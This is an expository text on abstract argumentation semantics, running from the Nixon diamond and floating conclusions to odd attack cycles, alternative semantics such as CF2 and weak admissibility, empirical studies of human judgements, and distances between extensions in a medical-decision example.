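Before I called A's government a terrorist government, the quarrel over negotiations consisted of two arguments that attacked each other. The best-known example of this graph concerns Richard Nixon, the American president, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers tend to be pacifists and Republicans tend not to be, which gives two arguments:

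- A: Nixon is a pacifist, because he is a Quaker.
- B: Nixon is not a pacifist, because he is a Republican.

The name "Nixon diamond" comes from the usual drawing, which has Nixon at the bottom, "Quaker" and "Republican" at the sides and "pacifist" at the top. As an argumentation framework, the example is A ⇄ B.

The grounded extension is empty because both arguments have an attacker. Each argument defends itself by attacking the other, so {A} and {B} are the preferred extensions, and both are also stable.

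The second preferred extension is possible only because the attacks form a cycle of even length. Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, proves that a finite graph without self-attacks can have more than one preferred extension only if it contains such a cycle. Suppose S and T are two different preferred extensions. Some member of one must attack a member of the other, or their union would be admissible and larger than both. Each set defends its members, so the attacked set has a member that attacks the attacker, the other set has a member that attacks this defender, and so on. If we follow the attacks backwards, we alternate between S and T until we return to an argument already visited. No argument on this path belongs to both sets, since each is conflict-free, so the return takes an even number of steps. But an even cycle does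 not guarantee a second evaluation. In the finished quarrel, i1 and a still attack each other, but i2 leaves only one evaluation.

### Committing and withholding

Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, compares three policies for deciding what someone who knows only these two facts about Nixon should believe. The first is to pick one extension and believe what it supports. Horty finds this sensible and common, since people with conflicting evidence often settle on one coherent view while knowing that others are available. But the policy does not determine what follows from the evidence, because two people, or one person on different days, can pick different extensions.

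Another policy is to endorse every conclusion that at least one extension supports. We then conclude both that Nixon is a pacifist and that he is not, although no single extension supports both. We can avoid the contradiction by saying only that there is good reason to believe each statement, which is true but leaves open whether to believe that Nixon is a pacifist.

Horty sees promise only in the sceptical policy, which accepts a conclusion only if every extension supports it. A sceptic believes that Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican, but takes no position on whether he is a pacifist.

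The first two policies are both called credulous, but they correspond to different parts of Dung's theory. Committing to a side means holding one preferred extension, and a person who does so can answer every objection in the graph. Credulous acceptance covers both A and B, although nobody can hold both at once. The case for withholding is that someone on the opposite side has equally good answers, so there is no basis for choosing between them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe this as a dilemma in *Value-based Argumentation*, since a person can accept neither side under grounded semantics and can accept either under preferred semantics, but without a reason to choose.

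### Belief and action

Prakken, in *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning*, argues that in some contexts people should reason sceptically about what to believe and credulously about what to do. His example is John, a lecturer who wants to finish a paper on Friday but has promised to give a talk in a distant town that day. He cannot write in a car or on a bus, and neither task matters more to him. It is rational for him to choose one, because otherwise he would do neither.

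John's friend Bob then tells him about a railway line to the town. John can write on a train, so he could do both. Another friend, Mary, warns that a strike will stop the trains on Friday. Bob doubts it, and John trusts Bob and Mary equally. The claims about the strike attack each other as the two plans did, but Prakken thinks John should not simply choose to believe Bob and set out for the station.

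Prakken's definition combines grounded and preferred semantics. We first compute the grounded extension of the whole graph. We then delete every argument that has a factual attacker, unless the grounded extension attacks that attacker. The preferred extensions of the remaining graph are the permitted positions. In John's case every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. We therefore delete both claims about the strike, along with the plan to take the train, which Mary's claim attacks. The plans to stay at home and to travel by road remain, and John may choose either. He could also have chosen the train under preferred semantics alone, while grounded semantics alone would not have supported any plan.

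Atkinson and Bench-Capon support this division with an idea from the philosopher John Searle. Beliefs have to fit the one actual world, so a question of fact has a right answer even if nobody knows it. When people act, they try to make the world fit their wishes, and many futures are possible, so two people with different wishes can choose differently without either being wrong.

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and Selim Berker similarly hold that one may choose either option when practical reasons are equally strong, but should suspend judgement when the evidence is equally strong on both sides. *Epistemic vs Practical Balancing of Reasons* (2021) disputes the claim about practical reasons. Suppose someone has ten free hours a week and equally good reasons to spend them with family or preparing lectures. In many ordinary cases, the sensible choice is to split the time. But if one billionaire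 offered $1,000 for exactly three hours with family and another offered the same for exactly seven, either three or seven hours would make sense, while an even split would earn nothing.

The paper concludes that the important difference is between reasons that favour a particular option and reasons that only push in a direction. Evidence always pushes in a direction, by raising or lowering confidence, so equal evidence on both sides leaves a person in the middle. The two-node graph does not record this difference. If a compromise is available, someone has to add it as a third argument that conflicts with both others.

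### Breaking the tie with a preference

A reason to rank one argument above the other can settle the matter. In the preference-based frameworks of Amgoud and Cayrol, a single ordering says which arguments are preferred to which. An attack then counts as a *defeat* only if its target is not preferred to the attacker:

x defeats y if and only if x attacks y and y is not preferred to x.

Dung's definitions then apply as before, with defeats in place of attacks.

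Suppose we learn that Nixon rarely went to Quaker meetings but spent his whole career in the Republican party, and so we prefer B to A. The attack from A to B then fails, while the attack from B to A still succeeds. B now has no successful attacker, so F(∅) = {B}. Since B defeats A, F({B}) = {B}, and {B} is the only complete extension. The sceptic and the credulous reasoner therefore agree that Nixon is not a pacifist.

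| Preference | Defeats | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | A ⇄ B | ∅ | {A} and {B} |
| B over A | B → A | {B} | {B} |
| A over B | A → B | {A} | {A} |

This works because the attack is mutual, so if a preference cancels one attack, the other remains. If the attack goes only one way, a preference can remove the conflict entirely. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the example of Sarah, who cannot go on holiday if she buys a new car. Suppose the graph contains only an attack from the car to the holiday. If Sarah prefers the holiday, her preference cancels that attack, and the definitions accept both arguments. She then plans to buy the car and go on holiday, which she cannot do. To avoid this, the graph must also include an attack from the holiday to the car.

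### Values and audiences

Bench-Capon derives preferences between arguments from the values they promote, following the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that an argument's force depends on its audience. A *value-based argumentation framework* adds to Dung's graph a set of values, a function val that assigns one value to each argument, and a set of audiences, each with its own ranking of the values. An argument x defeats y for an audience if x attacks y and that audience does not rank val(y) above val(x).

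In one of Bench-Capon's examples, one side wants to raise taxes to promote equality, and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Both sides agree that the policies would have these effects and that equality and enterprise are both good. If we draw the two arguments as attacking each other, the graph is the Nixon diamond again, but only the argument that promotes the value the audience ranks higher survives.

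More generally, Bench-Capon proves that an audience has exactly one preferred extension, which is nonempty, if every cycle of attacks includes arguments with at least two different values. In any such cycle, some argument with the value the audience ranks lowest attacks an argument with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. Once every cycle is broken, the finite graph of defeats is well-founded, so Dung's uniqueness theorem applies.

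The original diamond does not meet this condition. Whether Nixon is a pacifist is a question of fact, and Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank highest, because ranking anything above it would be wishful thinking. A and B therefore have the same value, so both attacks succeed and the tie remains for every audience. Only evidence can break the tie, such as the facts about his churchgoing in the invented example.

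Audiences with different values can agree on some arguments. Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it, and *subjectively acceptable* if at least one does. He illustrates the difference with a legal puzzle. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic, who is out. There are four arguments:

- A: Hal was justified, because he needed the insulin to save his life (life).
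- B: It is wrong to infringe other people's property rights (property).
- C: If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights (property).
- D: Hal could have taken the insulin even if he were too poor to pay, so he need not pay (life).

The attacks are D → C → B → A. If values are ignored, D and B are in and C and A are out, so Hal was not justified. An audience that ranks life above property accepts A, B and D, because D defeats C, which leaves B undefeated, but B's attack on A fails. An audience that ranks property above life accepts A, C and D, because D's attack on C fails and C defeats B. Both audiences agree that Hal was justified in taking the insulin but disagree about whether he must pay for it.

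The theorem guarantees one evaluation per audience, but the framework doesn't determine which audience is right. People who would have chosen different extensions under preferred semantics can now choose different rankings of values instead. This makes their disagreement more useful, because each side can see what the other would have to give up, but the disagreement may persist. Atkinson and Bench-Capon observe that nearly a fifth of US Supreme Court cases between 2000 and 2018 ended five to four.

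### An argument that belongs to both sides

Even without a preference between them, two arguments that attack each other may both defend another argument. Let A and B attack each other, let both attack C, and let C attack D. This graph comes from Baroni and colleagues and was also used in the experiment with half-recovered confidence. Its grounded extension is empty, and its preferred extensions are {A, D} and {B, D}. D is in both preferred extensions, although {D} alone is not admissible.

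The grounded extension omits D because A and B are labelled undecided, which leaves C undecided and therefore D as well. Accepting D requires reasoning by cases. If A is in, then C is out and D is in, and the same follows if B is in. The function F cannot reason this way because it adds an argument only when a single set already contains the argument's whole defence.

Ideal semantics, which *Algorithms for Argumentation Semantics* credits to Dung, Mancarella and Toni (2007), lies between these two forms of scepticism. The *ideal extension* is the largest admissible set that every preferred extension contains. *Parametric Properties of Ideal Semantics* requires an argument to belong to "an admissible set all of whose arguments are also skeptically accepted". The ideal extension always exists, because it is the union of all admissible sets that lie inside every preferred extension. This union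 also lies inside every preferred extension, so it is conflict-free, and it defends its members because each of the smaller sets defends its own. It contains the grounded extension, which is admissible and part of every preferred extension.

In the four-argument graph, D is the only argument that belongs to every preferred extension. The ideal extension must therefore be ∅ or {D}, and it is ∅ because {D} is not admissible. In other graphs, the ideal extension can be larger than the grounded extension, for instance when A and B attack each other and B also attacks itself.

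| Graph | Grounded extension | Ideal extension | In every preferred extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ⇄ B | ∅ | ∅ | nothing |
| A ⇄ B, and B attacks itself | ∅ | {A} | A |
| A ⇄ B, both attack C, and C attacks D | ∅ | ∅ | D |

### Horty's yacht

The question of whether a sceptic should accept D is a version of an older dispute about *floating conclusions*, which are conclusions that every extension supports but for different reasons. The name comes from Makinson and Schlechta, and the standard example, from Matthew Ginsberg, extends the Nixon diamond. As a Quaker, Nixon is presumably a dove, who thinks military force is never appropriate, but as a Republican he is presumably a hawk, who would use it at the slightest provocation. Both positions are extreme, so Ginsberg concludes that Nixon is certainly politically extreme, whichever he holds.

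Ginsberg's two extensions share a conclusion but no argument for it, whereas D is a single argument that belongs to both extensions. A rule that accepts only shared arguments would accept D but not Ginsberg's conclusion. The same worry applies to both, because each result is safe only if at least one of the two rival arguments is sound.

Horty doubts that a sceptic has to assume this. In his example, a man's parents are both dying, and each has half a million dollars. The man wants to reserve a yacht by paying a large deposit, which he will lose unless he inherits at least half a million within six weeks. He writes to his brother and sister, who have both talked to their parents and have never been known to be wrong, and he cannot ask anyone else. The brother replies that he will inherit their father's money and the man will inherit their mother's. The sister replies that she will inherit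 their mother's money and the man will inherit their father's. Both add that the man is in good financial shape.

The story fits the four-argument graph:

- A: The mother is leaving him her money, as his brother says.
- B: The father is leaving him his money, as his sister says.
- C: He does not have half a million dollars, so he cannot pay for the yacht.
- D: He will be able to pay and the price is good, so he should place the deposit.

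D belongs to both preferred extensions, so a sceptic who accepts every argument they share pays the deposit. Under grounded or ideal semantics, he has no accepted argument for paying it. He has none under Prakken's combined definition either, which deletes D because C is a factual argument that the grounded extension does not attack.

Horty would not pay, and neither would most of the people he described the case to, though he did no formal survey. At least one of the siblings must be wrong, and it is easy to imagine that both are. The father may be leaving his money to the brother and the mother hers to the sister, in which case the man gets nothing.

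To support this, he considers a case in which only the brother wrote. It would then have been reasonable to believe him and pay, since people constantly rely on sources that could be wrong. If the sister's letter should reduce the man's confidence that he will inherit, a floating conclusion is less secure than the same conclusion supported by one unopposed argument. A sceptic can then coherently set a standard that only the unopposed conclusion meets.

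Horty also explains why floating conclusions look safe. In classical logic, if B or C is true and each implies A, then A is true. The inference to a floating conclusion has the same form, but it assumes that one of the extensions is correct. Each extension represents what some credulous reasoner believes, and a sceptic has no general reason to think one of these reasoners must be right.

One objection to the example is that each letter contains two claims, which we could represent separately. There would then be four extensions, including one in which the man inherits nothing, and the floating conclusion would disappear. Horty calls this "wishful formalization", because it adjusts the input until the logic gives the desired answer. Another objection is that most people would risk a deposit of one dollar, so the verdict depends on the stakes. Horty replies that if this is right, a logic should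 grade conclusions by how well the premises support them, not only determine whether they follow.

### Prakken's reply

In *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning*, Prakken agrees with several of Horty's verdicts but attributes the problem to how the examples are represented. In another of Horty's stories, two spies report that the enemy has retreated. One says it went through the mountains, the other says it went along the river, and each calls the other route a diversion. Prakken agrees that the commander should not attack, but he says this is because of a general principle that the graph omits, namely that when two witnesses contradict each other, there is reason to trust neither.

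In the yacht graph, the principle becomes a fifth argument U, "the siblings contradict each other, so neither letter is reliable", which attacks both A and B. Nothing attacks U, so it is in, and A and B are out. C is therefore in and D is out. The graph has a single complete extension, {U, C}, and under all of Dung's semantics the man should keep his money. In Prakken's retelling of the inheritance case, the parents have apparently told their children conflicting things, so the reason for doubt is that the parents have not been candid. Horty leaves open who made the mistake.

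Prakken adds a case in which the floating conclusion seems right. Brygt Rykkje was born in Holland, so he is presumably Dutch, but he has a Norwegian name, so he is presumably Norwegian. Dutch people and Norwegians both tend to like ice skating, so it seems reasonable to conclude that he does too. The two generalisations conflict over his nationality, but the conflict gives no reason to distrust the statistics behind either. Similarly, a judge need not choose between two readings of a law if both make the defendant liable.

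He also argues that discarding arguments because of unresolved conflicts can make a reasoner less cautious. An earlier system of Horty's discards two equally strong arguments as soon as they conflict. Suppose Dixon is a Quaker and a Republican who lives in Chicago. As a Quaker he is presumably a pacifist and so has no gun, but as a resident of Chicago he presumably has one, and the first argument is stronger. Horty's system drops the argument for pacifism because it conflicts with the argument from Dixon's Republicanism. With no objection left, the system concludes that Dixon has a gun. Grounded semantics leaves the question open, because an undecided argument can still prevent another from being accepted. It therefore rejects floating conclusions without making this mistake.

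Horty's example shows that agreement among all the extensions is not enough, since the inference also requires at least one of them to be correct. Prakken shows that this is no reason to ban the inference, because a more detailed graph can block it where it fails and allow it where it works. But the simple graphs for the yacht and the skater have the same structure, so a semantics based only on structure cannot distinguish them. Someone has to decide that U belongs in one graph and not the other, and that decision already requires the judgement that the semantics was supposed to provide.

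Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, propose accepting floating conclusions by default and rejecting them when the conflict discredits the sources, as with the yacht, or when a plausible compromise does not support the conclusion. The second exception covers Ginsberg's Nixon, who might hold a moderate view because he is both a Quaker and a Republican. It also explains why two examples in Horty's paper differ. Mary works in Vancouver and her husband lives in Toronto, so she probably lives in one of the two cities. Carol works in College Park, Maryland, and her husband works in Alexandria, Virginia, but she could easily live in Washington, between them.

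The test can reject one conclusion and accept another drawn from the same conflict. If Anna says that a cup is red and Ben says that it is yellow, it may well be orange. Schuster and colleagues would therefore reject the conclusion that the cup has a primary colour, but accept that its colour has a longer wavelength than blue, which is also true of orange. They also tested the idea that conflicting beliefs cancel each other out while conflicting desires do not, and found that it fails for the skater, whose case involves only beliefs. They based their sorting of the examples on informal questioning, mostly of academics, and expect new examples to require further exceptions.

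In some cases an institution has already decided how to handle such a conflict. Schuster and colleagues describe a man whom police stop in a car with stolen jewellery, and who says he bought it. Stealing the jewellery and buying stolen goods are both crimes, so he is guilty of one or the other. A German court can convict him of the offence with the lighter penalty, but a Dutch court cannot convict him without evidence of which crime he committed.

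## The love triangle: three arguments attacking in a circle

The two arguments of the Nixon diamond form a circle of even length, so a reasoner can choose between them, but a circle of odd length may not allow such a choice. Dung illustrates this with a variant of the stable marriage problem, a classic puzzle about matching people by their preferences.

### Marriages as arguments

The original problem has equal numbers of men and women, each of whom ranks everyone of the opposite sex. The task is to marry them all so that no man and woman both prefer each other to their spouses. Matching graduating medical students to residency positions at American hospitals is a similar task, in which the students and hospitals rank each other.

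Dung turns each possible couple into an argument. The couple (m, w) attacks (m, w′) if the man m prefers w to w′, and it attacks (m′, w) if the woman w prefers m to m′. Dung proves that a set of couples solves the marriage problem exactly when it is a stable extension of this graph.

To see why, let S be a stable extension. Two couples that share a person always conflict, because the rankings allow no ties, so nobody in S has two spouses. S also attacks every couple outside it. Everyone must therefore be married, because if a man had no wife, some woman would have no husband, and nothing in S would attack the couple they could form. When S attacks a couple, one of the two people prefers the spouse they already have, so the marriages in S are stable. Conversely, if a set of marriages is stable, then for any man and woman who are not married to each other, at least one prefers their own spouse,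 and that marriage attacks the alternative.

Suppose Paul prefers Ruth to Sara and Tom prefers Sara to Ruth, but Ruth prefers Tom and Sara prefers Paul. The four possible couples form a circle:

Paul–Ruth → Paul–Sara → Tom–Sara → Tom–Ruth → Paul–Ruth.

The framework has two preferred extensions, each containing every second couple, and both are stable. In one, both men get their first choice, and in the other, both women do. The grounded extension is empty.

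### Three people who cannot settle

In Dung's variant, people may also marry someone of their own sex. A man and a woman love each other, meaning that each prefers the other to everyone else. Three other people love in a circle: p1 loves p2, p2 loves p3, and p3 loves p1. Dung keeps the ordered pairs of the original problem, which, read literally, would let p2 marry both p1 and p3, so each couple has to count as one argument whichever partner comes first.

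Nothing attacks the marriage of the man and the woman, and it attacks every other couple that includes either of them. Three couples remain:

- A: p1 and p2 marry.
- B: p3 and p1 marry.
- C: p2 and p3 marry.

A attacks B because p1 prefers p2 to p3. B attacks C because p3 prefers p1 to p2, and C attacks A because p2 prefers p3 to p1. The attacks form the cycle A → B → C → A.

Any two of these arguments conflict, so a conflict-free set contains at most one. {A} is not admissible, because C attacks A and A attacks only B. The same holds for {B} and {C}, so the empty set is the only admissible set and the only preferred extension. No set is stable, because each argument attacks only one of the other two.

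The three arguments cannot all be labelled in or out. If A is in, B is out and C is in, but C attacks A, so A should be out. If A is out, B is in and C is out, so A should be in. In and out have to alternate around a circle where each argument has one attacker, which is possible with four arguments but not with three. A self-attack is a circle of length one, so it has the same problem.

With all five people in the graph, the only preferred extension contains just the marriage of the man and the woman. There is still no stable extension, so stable semantics yields no result even for this couple, whose case is clear.

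### A missing solution need not be a mistake

Many researchers in logic programming believed that a knowledge base without a stable extension must contain an error. Dung replied that the graph describes the love triangle correctly, and that if anything is wrong, it is the three people's situation.

He finds a second example in the theory of cooperative games, where players form coalitions and divide what they earn together. An *imputation* is a list of what each player receives. One imputation dominates another if some coalition can earn enough to give its members the amounts listed in the first, and each of them gets more than under the second. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined a solution as a set of imputations that do not dominate one another, where every imputation outside the set is dominated by at least one inside it. If imputations are arguments and domination is attack,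 this is the definition of a stable extension.

Suppose that in a game with three players, any two or all three can earn 2 units together, but one alone earns nothing. The set {(1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1)} is a solution. None of these divisions dominates another, because only one player would gain from a switch, and that player can earn nothing alone. Under any other division of the 2 units, at least two players receive less than 1, and they would both do better by splitting the 2 units equally between themselves.

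This game also contains circles of three. For example, (1.2, 0.8, 0) dominates (0.8, 0, 1.2), which dominates (0, 1.2, 0.8), which dominates (1.2, 0.8, 0). This circle does not prevent a solution, because each of its imputations is also dominated by a member of the solution. An odd circle can therefore prevent a solution only if nothing outside the circle settles it. In the earlier five-argument graph, B settled the circle from outside.

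Von Neumann and Morgenstern expected every cooperative game to have a solution, but some twenty years later Lucas constructed a ten-person game that has none. Martin Shubik then pointed out that such games model meaningful economic systems. Dung concludes that stable extensions do not capture every meaningful system, and he proposes preferred extensions as solutions instead, since they always exist. However, a preferred extension can be empty, which weakens that guarantee. Dung claims only that the lack of a stable extension need not result from a wrongly drawn arrow, and his examples leave open that in some graphs it does.

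### When preferred and stable extensions agree

Dung also shows that every preferred extension is stable if the graph is *limited controversial*. An argument x *indirectly attacks* y if a path with an odd number of attacks leads from x to y, and *indirectly defends* y if a path with an even number does. If x does both, it is *controversial* with respect to y. In the love triangle, A is controversial with respect to B because it attacks B directly and also indirectly defends it through the four attacks A → B → C → A → B. A graph is limited controversial if it has no infinite sequence of arguments in which each is controversial with respect to the one before. A finite graph meets this condition exactly when it has no odd circles, where a self-attack counts as an odd circle.

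To prove the result, suppose a preferred extension S of such a graph is not stable, and let U be the arguments that S neither contains nor attacks. If some argument in U has no attacker in U, we can add it to S. Otherwise, we choose an x in U with respect to which no argument is controversial, and collect every argument in U that has an even path to x inside U. If one of these attacked another, it would also have an odd path to x, which would make it controversial with respect to x. The collection also defends itself, because every attacker in U has its own attacker in U, which is two steps back from the argument being defended and so is in the collection. We can therefore add the whole collection to S. In both cases S is not maximal, so it cannot be preferred, which contradicts our assumption.

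*When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* generalises this proof by varying which paths count. Mutual attacks turn out to be fairly harmless, because an argument can answer them itself. In a finite graph without self-attacks, all preferred extensions are stable if either of these conditions holds:

- every circle contains at least one mutual attack;
- every odd circle contains at least two mutual attacks.

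If B also attacked A in the triangle, the first condition would hold, and the only preferred extension would be {B}, which would also be stable. The second condition covers the circle of four, which has no mutual attacks and no odd circles.

Under a further condition, we can ignore some circles that an outside argument breaks. We disregard one attacker of an argument if a second attacker of that argument has fewer attackers, all of which also attack the first attacker. Suppose an argument P, which has no attackers, attacks A in the triangle. C has one attacker, B, so we disregard C's attack on A, and no circle is left. The only preferred extension is {P, B}, and it is stable.

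These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The paper also states that a finite graph has a stable extension if and only if some admissible set attacks every odd circle that contains at most one mutual attack. This criterion identifies which circles can prevent a stable extension, but one still has to find the admissible set.

### Is the empty answer right?

The empty answer is plausible for the three lovers, because any marriage among them would break up. It is less plausible for three witnesses in a circle, A, B and C, each of whom calls the next a liar. Suppose all three also discredit a fourth witness, D, and only D discredits a fifth, E. If the circle had only two witnesses, calling each other liars, this would be the four-argument graph from the Nixon section, and preferred semantics would accept E. It would also accept E with four witnesses in the circle. With three it accepts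 nothing, and it is hard to see why D should escape rejection just because the circle has an odd number of witnesses.

A similar doubt arises with the earlier graph in which an argument X attacks both itself and another argument Y, because Dung's semantics do not accept Y.

Semi-stable semantics picks the complete labellings with as few undecided arguments as possible. Every finite graph has at least one semi-stable extension, and whenever a stable extension exists, the semi-stable and stable extensions are the same. But semi-stable semantics does not help in the triangle or in the graph of X and Y, because the empty set is the only complete extension there and therefore the only semi-stable one.

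Stage semantics, which Bart Verheij introduced in 1996, does not require a set to defend its members. A *stage extension* is a conflict-free set S for which S ∪ S⁺ is as large as possible, again by set inclusion. In the triangle, {A} covers A and B, {B} covers B and C, and {C} covers C and A, so all three are stage extensions. In the other graph, {Y} is the only one. Dropping the defence requirement can have odd results. If P attacks Q, Q attacks R, and R attacks itself, then {P} covers P and Q, and {Q} covers Q and R, so both are stage extensions. Theextension {Q} accepts Q and leaves out P, although nothing attacks P.

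CF2 semantics, proposed by Baroni, Giacomin and Guida in 2005, avoids this by following the direction of the attacks. It divides the graph into *strongly connected components*, groups in which a path of arrows leads from any argument to any other. Starting with groups that no other group attacks, it accepts a maximal conflict-free set in each and deletes whatever that set attacks in later groups. If a deletion splits a later group, the procedure treats the pieces separately. In the last example, it accepts P first, which removes Q. The triangle is a single group, so its CF2 extensions are {A}, {B} and {C}. X and Y are separate groups. X cannot be accepted, so Y survives and {Y} is the only extension.

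Weak admissibility, which Baumann, Brewka and Ulbricht proposed in 2020, keeps the idea of defence but ignores attackers that could not be accepted. To test a conflict-free set S, we delete S and everything it attacks. S is weakly admissible if none of its attackers belongs to a weakly admissible set of the remaining graph. {Y} passes because only X remains, and X attacks itself. {A} fails in the triangle because deleting A and B leaves C without an attacker. *On Strong and Weak Admissibility in Non-Flat Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) describes ignoring self-attackers as a key feature of weak admissibility, but shows that this feature is lost in frameworks where assumptions can also support one another.

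The proposals differ more sharply in the case of the five witnesses. CF2 always accepts one of A, B and C, and whichever it is, D is out and E is in. Under weak admissibility, no member of the circle can be accepted, so their attacks on D do not count. {D} is then weakly admissible and E is out.

Bodanza (2025), in *Cogent argument extensions are weakly admissible but not vice versa*, discusses a smaller graph in which only one member of the circle attacks a fourth argument. The fourth argument is weakly admissible there too, but it fails a stricter test called cogency. A set of arguments is *cogent* if no other set beats it when the two are compared while ignoring all other arguments. The fourth argument loses to its attacker because it does not attack it in return.

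Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl (2026), in *Tenability and Weak Semantics*, object to a different part of the usual definition, the requirement that an admissible set answer all objections at once, even ones that contradict each other. They propose a debate in which a proponent and an opponent take turns adding arguments. Each must keep their own position free of conflict and answer the attacks on it, but the proponent can choose her reply to suit the arguments the opponent has made. A position is *tenable* if she can defend it whatever the opponent argues.

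A self-attacker can never enter such a debate, so Y is tenable. In the triangle, A is not tenable. The opponent plays C, and the proponent cannot answer with B, the only argument that attacks C, because A attacks B. Among the five witnesses, E is tenable even though no member of the circle is tenable alone. The opponent has to play D, and the proponent replies with A. Only C attacks A, and the opponent cannot play C because it also attacks D, which the opponent has already played.

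| Semantics | A → B → C → A | Y, attacked only by self-attacker X | Five witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| stable | no extension | no extension | no extension |
| preferred, semi-stable | ∅ | undecided | D and E undecided |
| stage, CF2 | {A}, {B} and {C} | in | D out, E in |
| weak admissibility | ∅ | in | D in, E out |
| tenability | none tenable | tenable | E tenable, D not |

### How people judge such graphs

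In *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, Cramer and Guillaume (2018) tested a graph with the same shape as that of the five witnesses, as part of the study of 130 Luxembourg students that also examined reinstatement. Twenty-five of the students, in five groups of five, read arguments based on scientific publications. Each student first judged the arguments alone, then discussed them with the group and judged them again.

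CF2 and preferred semantics differ here only on D and E. Of the 50 final judgements on D and E, 28 (56 per cent) matched CF2, which rejects D and accepts E. Six (12 per cent) matched preferred and grounded semantics, which leave both undecided, and 16 matched neither. The pattern was much weaker before the discussion, when 20 judgements matched CF2, 11 matched preferred semantics and 19 matched neither, according to Guillaume and colleagues. CF2 did not do significantly better than chance on these earlier judgements.

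Some students may have rejected the argument in the position of E because it relied on a chemistry encyclopedia from 1962, while the other publications dated from 2003 to 2008. Most students also drew an attack from E back to D, though this majority was not statistically significant. If E attacks D, then {E} is admissible and preferred semantics also accepts E and rejects D, so the result would not favour CF2. Guillaume and colleagues reply that the intended graphs predicted the students' answers better than the graphs the students drew, but this comparison pools the circle with two simpler graphs. The 50 judgements also came from only five discussions, so they are less independent than the statistical test assumes.

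Cramer and Guillaume (2019) followed this with a study of 61 students, described in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*. The study used twelve graphs of three to eight arguments, 60 arguments in total, and each student saw six of the graphs. The arguments were about buried treasure on an imaginary island, so that general knowledge would not affect the answers. For example, one islander might say that another is not trustworthy. The students also saw a drawing of each graph, and they again gave their final answers after a group discussion.

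The table shows how often each semantics predicted the final answer. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Semantics | All 61 students | 27 "non-grounded" students |
|---|---|---|
| CF2 | 75.5% | 79.8% |
| grounded | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| preferred | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| stage2 | 68.4% | 74.9% |
| semi-stable | 62.8% | 65.8% |
| stage | 62.8% | 67.0% |

Stage2 divides the graph as CF2 does but applies stage semantics within each group. Across all students, CF2 and grounded semantics matched the answers equally well, and better than the other four semantics. Grounded semantics had an advantage because it leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided. A student who ticked "undecided" whenever there was any doubt would match it almost perfectly.

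Cramer and Guillaume therefore looked for students who had reasoned differently. They first set aside 12 whose answers were often incoherent, for example accepting an argument along with its attacker. Of the other 49, they called 27 "non-grounded" because each gave at least one coherent answer that differed from the grounded prediction. CF2 predicted this group's answers best. Its lead over grounded semantics partly reflects how they chose the group, but its lead over the other four semantics is more informative.

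CF2 did worse than some rivals on only two arguments, both in a graph with a circle of six. With the circle numbered 1 to 6, CF2 permits {1, 4}, because adding any other argument would create a conflict. But {1, 4} does not attack 3 or 6, whereas {1, 3, 5} attacks every other argument in the circle. Wolfgang Dvořák and Sarah Gaggl had already criticised CF2 for this, and the students' answers supported their criticism. *SCF2* (2019) proposes a modified semantics that agrees with preferred semantics on this graph and predicts the students' answers better than preferred, semi-stable, stage or stage2 semantics. Since the proposal draws on the same experiment, it still needs to be tested on new graphs.

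CF2 also has a drawback that such experiments do not measure. Cramer and Guillaume note that in ASPIC+, semantics that give up admissibility, like CF2, can yield some conclusions without yielding everything that follows from them by strict rules. This violates a condition that Caminada and Amgoud introduced to rule out results such as accepting that John is married but not that he has a wife.

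## A medical decision: how many evaluations, how far apart, how hard to find

A doctor who has to decide quickly can start treatment X, start treatment Y, or wait for more data. Fichte, Hecher and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation*, model this decision with seven arguments:

- X: Start treatment X immediately.
- Y: Start treatment Y immediately.
- W: Collect more data before deciding.
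- B: X has strong short-term benefits.
- L: Y has fewer side effects.
- R: Without an immediate decision, X's long-term risks need evaluating first.
- E: Without an immediate decision, Y's effectiveness needs further testing.

Their graph has three stable extensions, one for each option: {X, B, E}, {Y, L, R} and {W, R, E}. All seven arguments are credulously accepted and none is sceptically accepted, so these two tests do not distinguish between X, Y and W.

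### The distance between two extensions

To compare whole extensions, Fichte and colleagues define the distance between S and T as the number of arguments that belong to one of them but not to both:

d(S, T) = |(S ∪ T) \ (S ∩ T)|.

| Options compared | Arguments in one extension only | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| start X, start Y | X, B, E, Y, L, R | 6 |
| start X, wait | X, B, R, W | 4 |
| start Y, wait | Y, L, E, W | 4 |

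The extensions for the two treatments share no argument, and W is the only argument rejected in both. The extension for waiting shares E with the one for starting X, and R with the one for starting Y. Fichte and colleagues conclude that the reasoning for starting X is closer to the reasoning for waiting than to the reasoning for starting Y. In general, they take a large distance between extensions as a sign of deep disagreement. If all the extensions of a graph lie close together, people who hold different ones still share most of their reasons.

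This reading depends on how finely someone has divided the material into arguments, because the distance gives every argument the same weight. Suppose we replace B with two arguments, one for each of two short-term benefits, and these two arguments always have the same status. The distance from starting X to starting Y rises to 7, and the distance from starting X to waiting rises to 5. Waiting is now closer to Y than to X, although nothing about the treatments has changed.

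The distance also doesn't distinguish between rejected and undecided arguments. This doesn't matter for stable extensions, where every argument left out is rejected. But in the Nixon diamond, the empty set and {A} are at distance 1, even though moving from one to the other changes the labels of both arguments.

### How fast the number of extensions grows

Three extensions are easy to compare by hand, but a slightly larger graph can have far too many. Suppose a graph consists of n separate copies of the Nixon diamond, so each argument attacks only its partner. Each pair has two preferred extensions and three complete ones, since a complete extension may also accept neither argument. The choices in different pairs are independent, so the whole graph has 2ⁿ preferred extensions and 3ⁿ complete ones.

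| Pairs | Arguments | Preferred extensions | Complete extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 243 |
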